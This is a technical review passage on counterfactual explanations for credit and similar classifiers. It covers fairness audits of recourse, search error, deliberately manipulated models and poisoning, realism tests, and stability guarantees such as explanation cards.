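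- What-If returns the closest approved person in the data.
- NICE builds a closer counterfactual from that person's feature values.
- MOC is an evolutionary (genetic) search that selects for several criteria at once, including distance and plausibility. Cavus and Yardimci kept the candidate with the smallest Gower distance.

This produced 3,357 counterfactuals, all valid. For each combination of dataset, model and search, they measured how much higher the disadvantaged group's average was for distance, number of features changed, and the margin by which the counterfactual's score cleared the threshold. They set negative differences to zero.

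They compared the results with the Friedman test, which ranks the alternatives within each block of comparable results and checks whether the rankings agree more than chance would explain:

| Gap in | Between model classes | Between search methods |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | p = 0.058 | p = 0.0136 |
| Features changed | p = 0.836 | p = 0.0739 |
| Score margin | p = 0.289 | p = 0.0039 |

What-If gave the largest burdens on the disadvantaged group. MOC's gaps in distance and in the number of features changed were close to zero on all five datasets.

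Cavus and Yardimci conclude that unequal recourse comes mainly from the search method, not the class of model, and that evolutionary search is the most equitable method. They argue that this is because What-If can only return people who are in the data, which penalises groups with few examples, whereas MOC, the evolutionary method, can try any combination of values.

The claim about model classes is weaker than it looks, because a p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. On the Taiwan data, the gap in the number of features changed was 0.78 for logistic regression and 0.15 for gradient boosting.

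### A fairer method or a more accurate one

There is another way to read the difference between search methods. Once the model, the distance function and the constraints are fixed, each person has one true distance to the nearest counterfactual, so the two groups have one true gap. No search can change it. Suppose that What-If (W) and MOC (M) report different gaps for the same people in groups A and B. Each reported gap is the true gap plus the difference in mean overshoot, so subtracting one from the other removes the true gap:

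$$\text{gap}_W - \text{gap}_M = (\bar o_B^{W} - \bar o_A^{W}) - (\bar o_B^{M} - \bar o_A^{M})$$

The whole disagreement is therefore measurement error. On this reading, a small gap from MOC does not make MOC fair. Its errors may be small, they may be equal in the two groups, or they may happen to offset a real gap.

Cavus and Yardimci's own explanation fits this reading well, since a shortage of approved people in the data does not move the model's boundary.

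The results for the score margin also suggest error. For a logistic regression with continuous features, the nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, where the margin is zero. A counterfactual well past the threshold could therefore move back towards the factual and keep the approval. Trees and categorical features make the score jump, so some margin can be unavoidable. The search methods differed most clearly on this measure, which suggests that they went past the boundary by different amounts for the two groups.

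It can still make sense to call a search method unfair. If a lender sends What-If's counterfactuals to its applicants, and these exaggerate the necessary changes more for women than for men, then women get worse advice. Switching to a better search would fix that. If every counterfactual must be a real person from the data, however, What-If is exact, and its gap is the true gap under that constraint. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) treat a mismatch between explanation and model as a separate source of unfair explanations, and warn that fair explanations do not imply a fair model. It is also a mistake to use a gap in the advice as evidence about the model.

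Computing exact distances for the same people under the same constraints would show which reading is right. If the exact gap is near zero, the gap found with What-If is not real. If it is as large as What-If's, the gap is real, and MOC missed it by overestimating distances more for the advantaged group. This test looks feasible, because practical exact methods exist for logistic regression and tree ensembles, and Cavus and Yardimci have published their models and code. It would take about 1,100 exact searches, one per person per model. An easier first step would be to keep the shortest of the three distances for each person, which gives a tighter upper bound on the exact distance than any one method.

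Auditors sometimes have practical reasons to leave out exact solvers. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) considered a comparison with MACE but found it unfeasible, because MACE supported only a few kinds of model and did not return the 100 varied counterfactuals per person that the study needed, whereas measuring burden requires only one.

### Chance and the cut-off at zero

Some of the reported gaps may be noise, because the German Credit groups were small. At least one group in another dataset must also have had fewer than 50 people, since groups of 50 in the other four datasets would have produced 3,600 counterfactuals even without German Credit.

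Setting negative gaps to zero makes the noise harder to recognise, because it adds an upward bias of about 0.4 standard errors, which grows with the spread of the distances. Suppose that individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.15 under What-If and 0.05 under MOC, with 50 people per group and no gap under either method. The expected scores are then 0.012 and 0.004, so What-If looks three times as unfair. The average distance gap in the study, before any attempt to correct the models, was 0.0076. Chance alone would produce that figure if distances had a standard deviation of about 0.095.

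The cut-off also hides any gap in the other direction. In the FICO data, the models approved people with shorter credit histories about 1.7 times as often as people with longer ones, although Cavus and Yardimci labelled the group with shorter histories disadvantaged. If people with longer histories also needed larger changes to be approved, the score would be zero.

The p-values may be too small as well. With three search methods and five datasets as blocks, the Friedman statistic cannot exceed 10, but it was 11.09 for the score margin. The test must have used smaller blocks, perhaps one for each combination of dataset and model. The test assumes that blocks are independent, but blocks that share a dataset are not.

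Cavus and Yardimci also tested whether making predictions fairer makes recourse fairer. Two methods, reweighting the training data and resampling it to equalise group sizes, improved many of the approval ratios but raised the average distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121 and 0.0125 respectively. A third method, which duplicates or removes cases near the boundary, cut the average gap in score margin from 0.200 to 0.0925. The true gap may have changed here, because each correction produced a new model. But the averages combine all three searches, so they also include any change in overshoot.

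### Opposite verdicts on the same network

An appendix to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, contains a starker disagreement. They trained an ordinary neural network on German Credit and measured the average MAD-weighted distance for rejected women and men with two gradient searches:

| Search | Women | Men | Apparently worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
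| Wachter and colleagues | 5.38 | 3.89 | Women |
| DiCE | 39.28 | 54.26 | Men |

Both rows contain upper bounds, so the true averages cannot exceed those in the first row. DiCE therefore overestimated the average by at least 33.9 for women and 50.4 for men, and its finding that men are worse off is not evidence about the network. The other search doesn't show which group is worse off either, because without certified lower bounds we know only that the true gap, women minus men, lies between −3.89 and 5.38.

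### Models built to mislead the search

Slack and colleagues showed that a model's owner could deliberately design the model to favour one group and still pass a fairness audit. In their scenario, the auditor searches for counterfactuals by following the gradient from a person's real record, so the search can stop at a local minimum. The owner shapes the model so that searches from the real records find only distant counterfactuals, while searches from slightly altered records find much closer ones. In one illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age.

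The owner trains the model's weights $\theta$ together with the alteration $\delta$, which is the same small vector for everyone. Write $N$ for the rejected members of the favoured group, $P$ for those of the protected group, and $A_\theta(x)$ for the counterfactual that the search returns from $x$. The first stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{N}\left[(f(x+\delta) - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{N}\left[d(x, x+\delta)\right]$$

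The first term keeps the model accurate, the second pushes the altered cases towards approval, and the third keeps the alteration small. The second stage fixes $\delta$ and adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{N}\left[d(x, A_\theta(x+\delta))\right] + \left(\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[d(x, A_\theta(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{N}\left[d(x, A_\theta(x))\right]\right)^2$$

The middle term makes recourse easy for favoured people when the owner alters their records. The last term closes the gap that an ordinary audit would measure.

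To minimise this, the owner has to know how the counterfactual moves when the weights change. Differentiating through every step of the search would be awkward, but there is a shortcut. When the search has converged, the gradient of its objective $G$ with respect to the counterfactual $x_{cf}$ is zero. After a small change in the weights, the counterfactual must move just far enough to make that gradient zero again, so

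$$\frac{\partial A_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial x_{cf}^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_{cf}}$$

Slack and colleagues tested this on German Credit, with women as the protected group, and on Communities and Crime, where the model predicts from 99 features whether an American community has violent crime. There the protected group was communities with a Black majority. They trained a separate model to deceive each of four searches. These are the average distances for Communities and Crime:

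| Search | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| A sparser version of it | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Prototypes (prefers cases near typical approvals) | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

In the first row, an auditor would find a gap of about 1%, but the alteration cuts the favoured group's distance by a factor of 20. The manipulation lowered accuracy on this dataset by at most 3.3 percentage points. It was weaker on German Credit, where the alteration cut average distances by a factor of 1.6 to 3. It is also less clear that the German Credit models would pass an audit, because the published group averages for the prototype search differ by 3.47 but the published disparity is only 0.06.

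The distances in the last column start from the real record, not the altered one, so they are upper bounds on the true distance. In the first row, the audit therefore overestimated the favoured group's distance by at least 33.5 on average. In effect, the owner trained the model to produce this overestimate. The table does not prove that the protected group is truly farther from approval, because its average of 35.68 is also only an upper bound and the same alteration might also help its members. The table does show that an owner could let chosen people gain approval through small changes without the audit revealing that option.

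Slack and colleagues tried three defences, mostly on the search of Wachter and colleagues:

- Adding random noise to the starting point reduced the owner's advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75%. Starting from a completely random case was less reliable. With the sparser search, it raised the advantage from 2.3 to 7.4.
- Searching over fewer features made the manipulation less effective, with little effect on accuracy.
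- A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

Slack and colleagues also call for explanations with optimality guarantees. These would remove the cause of the problem, because an exact solver's answer does not depend on where a search starts. Their own networks would be difficult to check this way, because they had four layers of 200 units with a curved activation function, and the exact encoding for ReLU networks does not apply to them. An auditor could at least combine several unrelated searches, and it would help not to announce them in advance. Slack and colleagues leave open, however, whether a model trained to mislead auditors who use one search would also mislead those who use another.

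An attacker may not need to control the training procedure to make recourse harder. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues show in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that tampering with the training data can do this for one person, a subgroup or everyone. If the tampering moves the boundary itself, an exact search will measure the longer distance correctly but will not reveal its cause.

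The simplest manipulation is to choose which explanation to disclose, without changing the model. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's real procedure. In their example, a rejected woman has five valid counterfactuals. The one with the fewest changes alters her income and gender. To hide the role of gender, the provider can claim to rank by normalised Euclidean distance instead. That ranking is also standard, and its top counterfactual leaves gender unchanged.

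Hinns and colleagues found that ordinary variation between explanations often exceeded the effect of cherry-picking on distance, plausibility and sparsity, so an auditor may miss cherry-picking even with full access to the procedure. They recommend reproducible, standardised procedures rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. An auditor who compares groups has the same freedom to choose, and could limit it by specifying the search, distance function and constraints before seeing any gaps between groups. This stops the auditor from choosing a procedure for its results, but the procedure can still overshoot more for one group than another.

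### Subgroup audits

Kavouras and colleagues built a tool called FACTS to look for unfairness within smaller groups, such as women in sales jobs. It sorts continuous features such as age into bands, then lists the combinations of values shared by at least 1% of the rejected members of each protected group. It takes candidate actions from combinations that are common among approved people. For each subgroup, it applies every suitable action to every member and records how many the model then approves. FACTS produced 12,880 subgroups on the Adult data with sex as the protected feature.

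One finding concerned salespeople aged 41 to 50. Moving to an executive or managerial job led to approval for 40% of the men, while no listed action led to approval for more than 7% of the women. The published percentages are consistent with 31 of 78 men and 5 of 72 women, a difference of about five standard errors. If 12,880 differences were all due to chance, the largest would typically be about four standard errors, so this difference is probably real.

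Another finding, about unmarried white people of the same age who did not live with family, is much more fragile. Getting married worked for 70.49% of the women, while no action reached 70% for the men, so FACTS gave the subgroup an infinite unfairness score against men. The subgroup had fewer than 150 women, so one fewer success would have put them below 70% too and erased the finding. The share of people the actions could help, another of the tool's measures, differed between the sexes by only 11 percentage points.

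FACTS measures distance with weights that Kavouras and colleagues set by hand. A step in education adds 3, a new occupation 4 and a change of marital status 5. A person's distance is the smallest among the listed actions that work for them. The tool tries every listed action, so it makes no search error within the list, but the list may omit an action with a smaller distance. People in a subgroup marked "No recourses" may therefore still have recourse. Most approved people in the Adult data are men, so the list may also suit men better. Kavouras and colleagues do not compare their distances with exact minimums, although the model they audited was a logistic regression, for which an exact search is quick.

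*FACEGroup* forms subgroups differently. It links two cases in a graph when a change from one to the other is feasible, and each connected part of the graph becomes a subgroup.

Sharma and colleagues looked for unfairness to individuals in the Adult data. For 100 rejected people, they ran their genetic search once with race or gender fixed and once with it free to change. A much closer counterfactual in the second run suggests that the model relies on the protected feature. Freeing a feature cannot increase the true distance to the nearest counterfactual, but two runs of a genetic search can also differ by chance. Repeating the first run several times would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

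### Methods that equalise recourse

Some methods try to remove unequal recourse by changing the model. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that Gupta and colleagues' training method works only with recourse methods that map people directly to the boundary. That training method and the causal approach of von Kügelgen and colleagues both require everyone's protected attributes at training time, and lenders often lack these. Barrainkua and colleagues' own method, MISOB, does not need them, because the extra weight it gives to some people does not depend on their group. All of these methods can change the true distances, though their developers may still measure the improvement with an inexact search.

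Other methods keep the model fixed and change the counterfactuals that people receive. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) trains a reinforcement learning agent to propose up to five actions for a whole population. The agent earns more reward when the actions work for many people, work equally often in both groups and require small changes. In the individual version, each person takes the closest action that works for them. In the group version, the agent looks for an action that works for at least 75% of both groups.

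Distance here means Gower distance to the best of the proposed actions, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. Ezzeddine and colleagues report no exact distances and no estimate of the error, but they do give each group's average under several methods. The groups are defined by race in the Adult data and by gender in SSL, a criminal justice dataset:

| Dataset | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 |
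|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | NICE | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| Adult | DiCE | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| Adult | Prototypes | 0.406 | 0.427 |
| Adult | New method, individual version | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| SSL | New method, individual version | 0.093 | 0.136 |
| SSL | New method, group version | 0.191 | 0.192 |

On the Adult data, NICE and DiCE make group 1 look worse off, while the prototype search makes group 2 look worse off. The prototype averages are especially unreliable because that search succeeded for only 54% of group 1 and 38% of group 2. The new method could change only three features but still found much closer counterfactuals than these older methods, so their distances must be mostly overshoot.

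On SSL, the individual version left a gap of 0.043, which the group version almost eliminated by giving both groups more distant counterfactuals. The average distance doubled for group 1 and rose by about 40% for group 2. The group version also reached slightly more people, but too few to explain the whole increase for group 1. Both versions used the same model, so the true gap did not change.

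## Is the counterfactual realistic, and does it still hold a small step away?

Exact solvers would eliminate the disagreements between auditors' search methods, but the nearest counterfactual could still be a poor explanation. It may describe a person unlike anyone in the data. It also lies on the decision boundary, so an applicant who reaches it and then changes slightly may be rejected again.

### Approvals where there are no data

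A classifier gives a decision even for cases far from anything in its training data. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two models that classify iris flowers by two measurements. Both get about 78% of the test cases right. One, a random forest of three trees, puts a small square of one class inside another class's region. The other, a support vector classifier, can draw a smooth curved boundary, and it assigns a corner of the plot to a class although no training data lie near that corner.

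Regions that contain few real cases barely affect accuracy, but they do affect counterfactuals, because the search looks for the closest change of decision. An exact solver will find a small pocket of approvals next to the original case that a weaker search may miss. A better search can therefore return unrealistic counterfactuals more often, unless the constraints exclude them.

### Tests of realism

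The simplest tests measure how far the counterfactual is from cases in the data. Liedeker and colleagues average the distance to the five nearest neighbours. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, average the distance to all the observed cases in the target class, but this average can fail to show that a counterfactual lies where there are no data. Suppose half of a lender's approved applicants earn £20,000 and half earn £80,000. A counterfactual income of £50,000 is £30,000 away from every applicant's income. A counterfactual income of £20,000 matches half the group and is £60,000 away from the rest, so its average distance is the same, although nobody in the group earns £50,000. The five-neighbour test would distinguish the two, but it depends just as much on the choice of distance function.

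Altmeyer and colleagues also compare a set of counterfactuals with the target class, using a statistic that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show whether one person's counterfactual is realistic. Nearest counterfactuals would also score badly even if each was realistic, because they cluster along the decision boundary, unlike real cases.

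Density models estimate how common each combination of values is. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, add a constraint to the search:

$$\hat{p}_{y'}(x_{cf}) \geq \delta$$

Here $\hat{p}_{y'}$ is the estimated density of the target class and $\delta$ is a threshold the user picks. The density estimate is a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, so the test assumes that such a mixture fits the data.

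With many features, high density is also a weaker sign of realism than it seems. If 100 features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the density is highest for an applicant who is exactly average on every feature, but almost all applicants are about 10 units away from that point. The perfectly average applicant would pass any minimum-density threshold that a real applicant could pass, even though practically nobody is like that.

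The trust score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018 to judge whether a prediction is reliable, divides an input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. An approved counterfactual that is 0.02 from the approved cases and 0.06 from the rejected ones scores 3. One that is 0.2 from the approved cases and 0.6 from the rejected ones also scores 3, so a high score does not show that the counterfactual is near any data.

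### Justified counterfactuals

All these tests look at where the counterfactual is relative to the data and ignore the boundary in between. A counterfactual can be close to an approved applicant and still lie in a separate pocket of approvals that contains no data. Laugel and colleagues therefore require a connection. They call a counterfactual $e$ justified if some training case $a$ has the same decision, the model is right about $a$, and a continuous path runs from one to the other without crossing the boundary. In symbols, there must be a continuous function $h$ with

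$$h(0) = a, \quad h(1) = e, \quad f(h(t)) = f(e) \;\text{ for all } t \in [0,1]$$

Nobody can query a model at every point of a path, so researchers instead use a chain of cases that all get the same decision, with each step shorter than a small distance $\varepsilon$.

Their algorithm estimates how many of the counterfactuals around a factual are unjustified:

1. Find $a_0$, the closest training case that the model correctly puts in another class, and take the ball around the factual that just reaches it.
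2. Sample many random cases in the ball and run the model on them.
3. Find the distance from each sampled case to its nearest sampled neighbour, and set $\varepsilon$ to the largest of these distances.
4. Keep the cases with the same decision as $a_0$ and link any two that are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Those with a chain to $a_0$ are justified.
5. If some clusters remain unlinked, sample the shell between $a_0$ and the next closest correctly classified case, $a_1$, and try to link them through it. Continue outwards until every cluster is linked to a training case or has stopped growing.

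The clusters that never connect are unjustified. The fifth step is needed because a path may leave the ball and come back, or lead to a different training case.

Laugel and colleagues ran this for every test case in four datasets, with a forest of 200 trees on each and a support vector classifier as a second model for the Boston housing data:

| Dataset and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
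|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 7% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 6% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 27% |

The shares in the last column varied greatly from case to case. Some types of model have no unjustified counterfactuals. Logistic regression, for example, has a flat boundary, so each class forms a single connected region.

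They then tried three search methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the recidivism data, only 2% to 6% of the counterfactuals the searches found were unjustified, much better than a random pick. On Iris the share was 30% to 37%, but few Iris cases can have met the condition, given the average in the table. Growing Spheres, which looks for the closest change of decision, did no better than the other two methods on any dataset. One of the others maximises the model's confidence, and the other changes as few features as possible. Laugel and colleagues suggest that both tend to end up farther from the factual, so some of the improvement comes with a greater distance.

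The algorithm is meant for data with few features, and extending it to high-dimensional data was left to future work. In high dimensions, its steps become too long. Among 10,000 random cases in a ball, a typical case's nearest neighbour is about 0.01 of the radius away in two dimensions, but more than 0.6 of the radius away in twenty. Steps that long can jump over a rejected region, so the algorithm would call nearly every counterfactual justified. An auditor with one counterfactual to check can do better by querying the model at closely spaced points on the straight line from it to a correctly approved case. If the model approves all of them, the counterfactual is very probably justified. If it rejects some, a curved path of approved points may still connect the two.

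Justification is also a weak requirement, because it rules out isolated pockets but does not show that a case is common or even possible. The original invented lender approves everyone with at least 32 points, and these cases form a single region. An applicant with no income, £64,000 in savings and no loans has exactly 32 points, and so is a justified counterfactual if the lender has correctly approved anyone.

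### The dispute over realism

A popular way to get realistic counterfactuals is to train a second model on the data. REVISE, for example, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. REVISE searches over these numbers, and the autoencoder turns each candidate back into a full case that resembles the data.

The objection is that the counterfactual then reflects two models, and the reader cannot tell which of them is responsible for it. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a method can find plausible counterfactuals even for a classifier that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. For example, a lender's classifier might learn from a few odd records to approve anyone with exactly seven open loans. An autoencoder trained on ordinary applicants would rarely reconstruct someone with seven loans, so the search would recommend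 a higher income instead and fail to reveal the classifier's fault.

In earlier work, published in 2024, Altmeyer and other colleagues had proposed a separate criterion called faithfulness. The 2026 paper places it beside plausibility:

$$\text{Plausibility: } P(x' \in \mathcal{X} \mid y^{+}) = 1 - \delta \qquad \text{Faithfulness: } P(x' \in \mathcal{X}_\theta \mid y^{+}) = 1 - \delta$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual, $y^{+}$ is the target class and $\delta$ is a small number. $\mathcal{X} \mid y^{+}$ is the distribution of real cases in that class, and $\mathcal{X}_\theta \mid y^{+}$ is the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has learned for it. A plausible counterfactual is consistent with the data, and a faithful one is consistent with what the model has learned about the data.

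An ordinary classifier has no explicit distribution of inputs, so the search method ECCCo derives one from the classifier's scores. It defines the energy of a case as minus the raw score for the target class, treats low-energy cases as typical of that class, and penalizes high energy during the search. ECCCo finds plausible counterfactuals only if the classifier has learned what plausible members of the class look like, so a strange-looking result is evidence about the classifier.

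This criterion also has a weakness, because two models could treat every applicant identically and still differ in which counterfactuals count as faithful. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into probabilities with softmax, a formula that depends only on the differences between the classes' scores. Adding the same amount to every class's score for a given case therefore changes its energy but not its probabilities or decision.

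There is also a good case for plausibility. Laugel and colleagues argue that a diagnosis explanation not based on existing medical cases would be useless to a physician, and possibly dangerous. Applicants who follow a lender's advice should likewise resemble people who have repaid their loans. If the applicants resemble nobody in the data, the lender has no evidence that they will repay, and may well correct the model before they reapply.

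The two sides want counterfactuals for different purposes. Someone looking for faults in a model should search without a realism constraint, because the unrealistic counterfactuals are the faults, while someone advising an applicant should include the constraint. An auditor can run both searches and compare the distances. If the nearest counterfactual is at 0.01 and the nearest plausible one is at 0.05, most of the apparent ease of approval comes from cases that do not occur.

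The realism test can create a gap in recourse distance between groups, even if the classifier treats them alike. A density model fitted mostly to one group may give low densities to ordinary members of a smaller group. The test would then rule out realistic counterfactuals for the smaller group and lengthen its recourse distances.

### Training the classifier for better counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues think that the classifier should change if its faithful counterfactuals are implausible. Their method, counterfactual training, searches for counterfactuals while the model is still learning and adds two main terms to the usual training loss. The first is

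$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^{+}, y^{+}) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{CE}, y^{+})$$

where $\mathcal{E}_\theta$ is the energy, $x^{+}$ is a real case from the target class and $x'_{CE}$ is a finished counterfactual. Minimising this difference makes real cases look more typical of the class and the current counterfactuals less so. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two effects balance out. The second term reuses unfinished counterfactuals in which every feature has changed only slightly. It treats them as adversarial examples and trains the model to keep their original label. If a feature such as age cannot change, the method ignores any implausibility in it, which pushes the model to rely more on the other features.

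These are the results for four real tables, compared with an ordinary neural network. In the last two columns, the search could not change age:

| Dataset | Average distance to the target class | Distance from factual to counterfactual | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No clear change | No clear change | 99% → 70% |
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 10% lower | 18% higher | 100% → 74% |
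| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 66% lower | 100% → 97% |

The distances include only valid counterfactuals, so the 18% increase for credit card default may be an underestimate. The large improvement on Give Me Some Credit came with a substantial loss of accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed on the other datasets, and the models became much more resistant to adversarial attack.

The experiments also support the objection to second models. Training worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. With counterfactuals from REVISE, the improvements in plausibility were smaller and more variable, and plausibility was more likely to get worse. ECCCo had some advantage, though, because the main evaluation also used it to generate the test counterfactuals.

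Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that plausible counterfactuals require larger changes, because the training removes unrealistic ones that require only small changes. They also warn that a model's owner could misuse the method by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change. Protecting age is not enough if another feature, such as years of employment, carries much the same information.

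### What an applicant takes for granted

A counterfactual is stable if it keeps its decision when its features change slightly. When features are continuous, the exact nearest counterfactual is never stable, because it lies on the decision boundary and even the smallest step back towards the original input reverses the decision. If the boundary is flat, a small random step from that point has an even chance of reversing the decision.

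Günther and colleagues use a loan example in their 2026 paper on explanation cards to show how much an applicant takes for granted. A 32-year-old has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in an account. The bank rejects her and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan, and any advice she passes on to others, relies on conditions that the bank never mentioned. Write $f$ for the model's score, $t$ for the threshold for approval, $x_0$ for her current case and $x_C$ for the counterfactual:

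- **Monotonicity:** more of the same change does no harm. For a feature $j$ such as the balance, $f(x_C + \lambda e_j) \geq t$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$, where $e_j$ raises feature $j$ alone.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the model approves everyone in some box around the counterfactual. There are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$, one for each feature, such that $f(x) \geq t$ whenever $l < x < u$.
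- **Stability around the input:** the same change works for similar applicants. There is a box around $x_0$ in which $f(x) < t \leq f(x + (x_C - x_0))$, so the model rejects everyone in it now but would approve them after the change.

Monotonicity in the balance means that $15,000 or $20,000 would also be enough, but only for a 32-year-old who earns $50,000. When the applicant reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, so her plan depends on the second condition. The third condition matters to a friend in a similar position who wonders whether saving another $10,000 would work for them too. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of box makes a counterfactual informative in their technical sense, while monotonicity alone does not.

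### How to compute a card

An explanation card gives the applicant the counterfactual along with the conditions under which it holds. For a single decision tree, the provider can read these off the leaves. The paper doesn't give a tree for the loan example, but suppose that the bank's tree contains these two leaves:

- Rejected: age at most 36 and balance at most $8,000.
- Approved: age at most 36, income above $45,000 and balance above $12,000.

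The counterfactual falls in the approved leaf, and that whole leaf is its region of stability. The applicant's plan ends at age 34 with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000, which is inside the leaf, so the plan will work. If she took five years instead of two, she would be 37, and the card would no longer guarantee approval.

To find the applicants for whom the same change works, the provider shifts the approved leaf back by $10,000, the size of the change, so its balance condition becomes "above $2,000". The provider then keeps only the part that overlaps with the rejected leaf, which covers people aged 36 or younger with an income above $45,000 and a balance between $2,000 and $8,000. Someone with a balance of $1,000 would reach only $11,000 and still be rejected.

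The nearest counterfactual in this tree has a balance just above $12,000, so the bank's suggestion is almost $2,000 higher than necessary. That margin helps the applicant, because without it a small bank fee could make her lose the loan.

Günther and colleagues made a card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It suggests that an applicant with no savings open a savings account and save 100 DM. This works as long as the savings stay above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. A second card, for a tree that predicts income, suggests a master's degree and 32 working hours a week. Its guarantee does not extend beyond a master's degree, so a doctorate might undo the favourable prediction, which few people would guess from the counterfactual alone.

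The paper presents counterfactual cards only for single trees. A forest's prediction stays constant wherever a case remains in the same leaf of every tree, so a provider could use the overlap of those leaves as the box. For the invented lender with three trees, the nearest counterfactual has an income just above £33,000 and savings just above £10,000. The leaves that contain it overlap only for incomes between £33,000 and £35,000, because the first tree splits at £35,000. But the lender also approves everyone with a higher income and the same savings, so the card would show an upper income limit that does not exist. With a hundred deep trees, the overlap could be too small to be useful.

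A neural network has no leaves from which to read a box, but an auditor could propose one and use a verifier to prove that the model approves everyone in it. Verifiers should handle this well, since most of the problems in their annual contest already involve boxes. Finding the largest provable box would take many such proofs, and there may be several boxes that cannot be enlarged further. One might allow a wide range of ages and another a wide range of incomes, so the provider would have to decide which matters more to the applicant.

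A card also doesn't show whether its counterfactual is the nearest one. Günther and colleagues found their counterfactuals with DiCE's genetic search, which isn't guaranteed to find the nearest. They have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real users.

### Similar people with different answers

Two nearly identical applicants may also get very different counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues call this "instability" and measure it as the expected distance between an applicant's counterfactual and the counterfactual for a slightly altered copy of that applicant. Unlike the stability of the explanation cards, instability concerns changes to the applicant's original data. They consider it a matter of individual fairness, since similar people should get similar explanations.

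For a linear classifier and nearest counterfactuals, they derive an exact result. If every feature of the factual receives independent random noise with a variance of 1, the expected squared Euclidean distance between the two counterfactuals is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_{cf} - x'_{cf} \rVert^2\right] = d - 1$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The nearest counterfactual is the point on the flat boundary directly opposite the factual. Noise towards or away from the boundary does not move that point, while noise in the other $d - 1$ directions moves it by the same amount as the factual. Artelt and colleagues call this a curse of dimensionality. In experiments with artificial data, instability also grew with the number of features for a decision tree and another nonlinear classifier.

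The growth in instability is less alarming than it sounds, because the total noise also grows with the number of features. When the noise has variance 1 in every feature, the expected squared distance between the original and the altered copy is $d$, the number of features. With 20 features, the counterfactual moves an expected squared distance of 19, slightly less than the 20 the person moves. If the total noise stayed the same as features were added, instability would barely increase. The experiments on artificial data also used the same noise per feature, so they do not separate the effect of adding features from the effect of adding noise.

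The comparison between nearest and plausible counterfactuals does not have this problem, since both face the same noise. Artelt and colleagues used three kinds of classifier on each of three datasets. These are the ranges of the median L1 distance between a person's counterfactual and the altered copy's:

| Dataset | Nearest counterfactuals | Plausible counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | 9.3 to 10.2 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
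| Breast cancer | 23.3 to 24.1 | 21.4 to 23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.7 to 57.7 | 48.8 to 49.5 |

Plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine comparisons. The difference was much larger for wine than for the other two datasets, where it was only 4% to 14%. A density constraint probably helps by steering similar people towards the same crowded region. Low instability is not enough on its own, however, because a method that gave everyone the same counterfactual would have none.

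When the decision boundary is curved, even an exact solver can give neighbours opposite advice. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) gives the example of a model that rejects everyone inside a circle of radius $r$ and approves everyone outside it. Two applicants just either side of the centre are almost identical, but their nearest counterfactuals are on opposite sides of the circle, $2r$ apart. Any method that returns only the nearest counterfactual has this problem.

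Leofante and Potyka therefore suggest returning several counterfactuals. If a method lists every counterfactual that is at most $\varepsilon$ farther away than the nearest one, then two applicants less than $\varepsilon/2$ apart will each find the other's nearest counterfactual on their own list. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the two applicants' distances to their nearest counterfactuals, and let $s$ be the distance between the applicants. By the triangle inequality, the first applicant's nearest counterfactual is at most $s + D_1$ from the second applicant, and $D_1$ is at most $s + D_2$. That counterfactual is therefore at most $D_2 + 2s$ from the second applicant, which is less than $D_2 + \varepsilon$. The full list can be extremely long or even infinite, so they select a smaller, varied set and test its robustness by experiment.

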